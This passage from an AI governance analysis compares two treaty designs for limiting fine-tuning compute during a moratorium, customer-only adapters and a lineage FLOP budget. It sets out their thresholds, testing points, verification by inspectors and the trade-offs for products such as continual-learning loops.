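The first, *customer adapters only*, keeps the base model fixed. Providers may train adapters of up to 300 million parameters on models that were already in public service when the moratorium began. Each adapter must be trained on a single customer's data, and nobody may merge or stack adapters. Training along an adapter's line of descent may total up to 10^21 FLOP, with tests for dangerous skills at 10^20 FLOP and at each doubling after that. Larger jobs need approval.

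The second, a *lineage budget*, lets providers change any weights and use any data. It uses the same limits as the MIRI draft but applies them to the running total of FLOP across a line of descent. Training needs supervision once that total passes 10^22 FLOP and must stop at 10^23. General capability tests begin at 10^21 FLOP.

| Work on the 70-billion-parameter model | Customer adapters only | Lineage budget |
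|---|---|---|
| Monthly ticket adapter for nine years (9.1 × 10^20 FLOP) | Allowed, with four tests | Allowed without tests |
| LoRA on 10 billion tokens of case law (2.8 × 10^21) | Needs approval | Allowed, with two tests |
| The s1 recipe (at most 5.5 × 10^19) | Allowed without a test | Allowed without a test |
| Daily updates on a billion tokens | Banned from the first day | Supervised after day 24, banned after day 238 |
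| Repairing a flaw in the base model | Banned without an exception | Allowed within the budget |

The lineage budget allows more kinds of work, but it may not protect the products it seems designed for. A loop like Composer's, with 2 billion tokens every five hours, would pass 10^23 FLOP in 25 days on this model. A company could continue only by training on much less data, which would not suit Cursor's large batches. Inspectors would also need a record of every update, since a missing job would make the total too low.

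The customer-adapter design looks like the better starting point for governments that distrust each other. Inspectors could confirm that the base hasn't changed, check the size of each adapter and use chip-hours to rule out large jobs. They would need the provider's records mainly to check whose data trained each adapter and how many times a customer had updated it. The design also fits the evidence that separately trained adapters don't combine into one much better model. Its main drawback is that no model in wide use could learn from its users, which some companies would consider a serious loss.

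Neither design stops the s1 recipe, and a limit low enough to stop it would also block many ordinary customers. Restricting the allowance to models already being served to the public reduces the danger, but it helps less with older open models that never had reasoning training.

The customer-adapter design would need an exception for repairs to the base model. The exception might allow up to 10^21 FLOP, or 2.4 billion tokens, per repair, and require the provider to use only listed methods and fully retest the model before release. Customers' adapters may work less well on the repaired weights, because the provider trained them on the old ones. If all 5,000 customers had to retrain, that would take another 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, so the treaty should let them repeat their original training jobs without counting them against their allowances.
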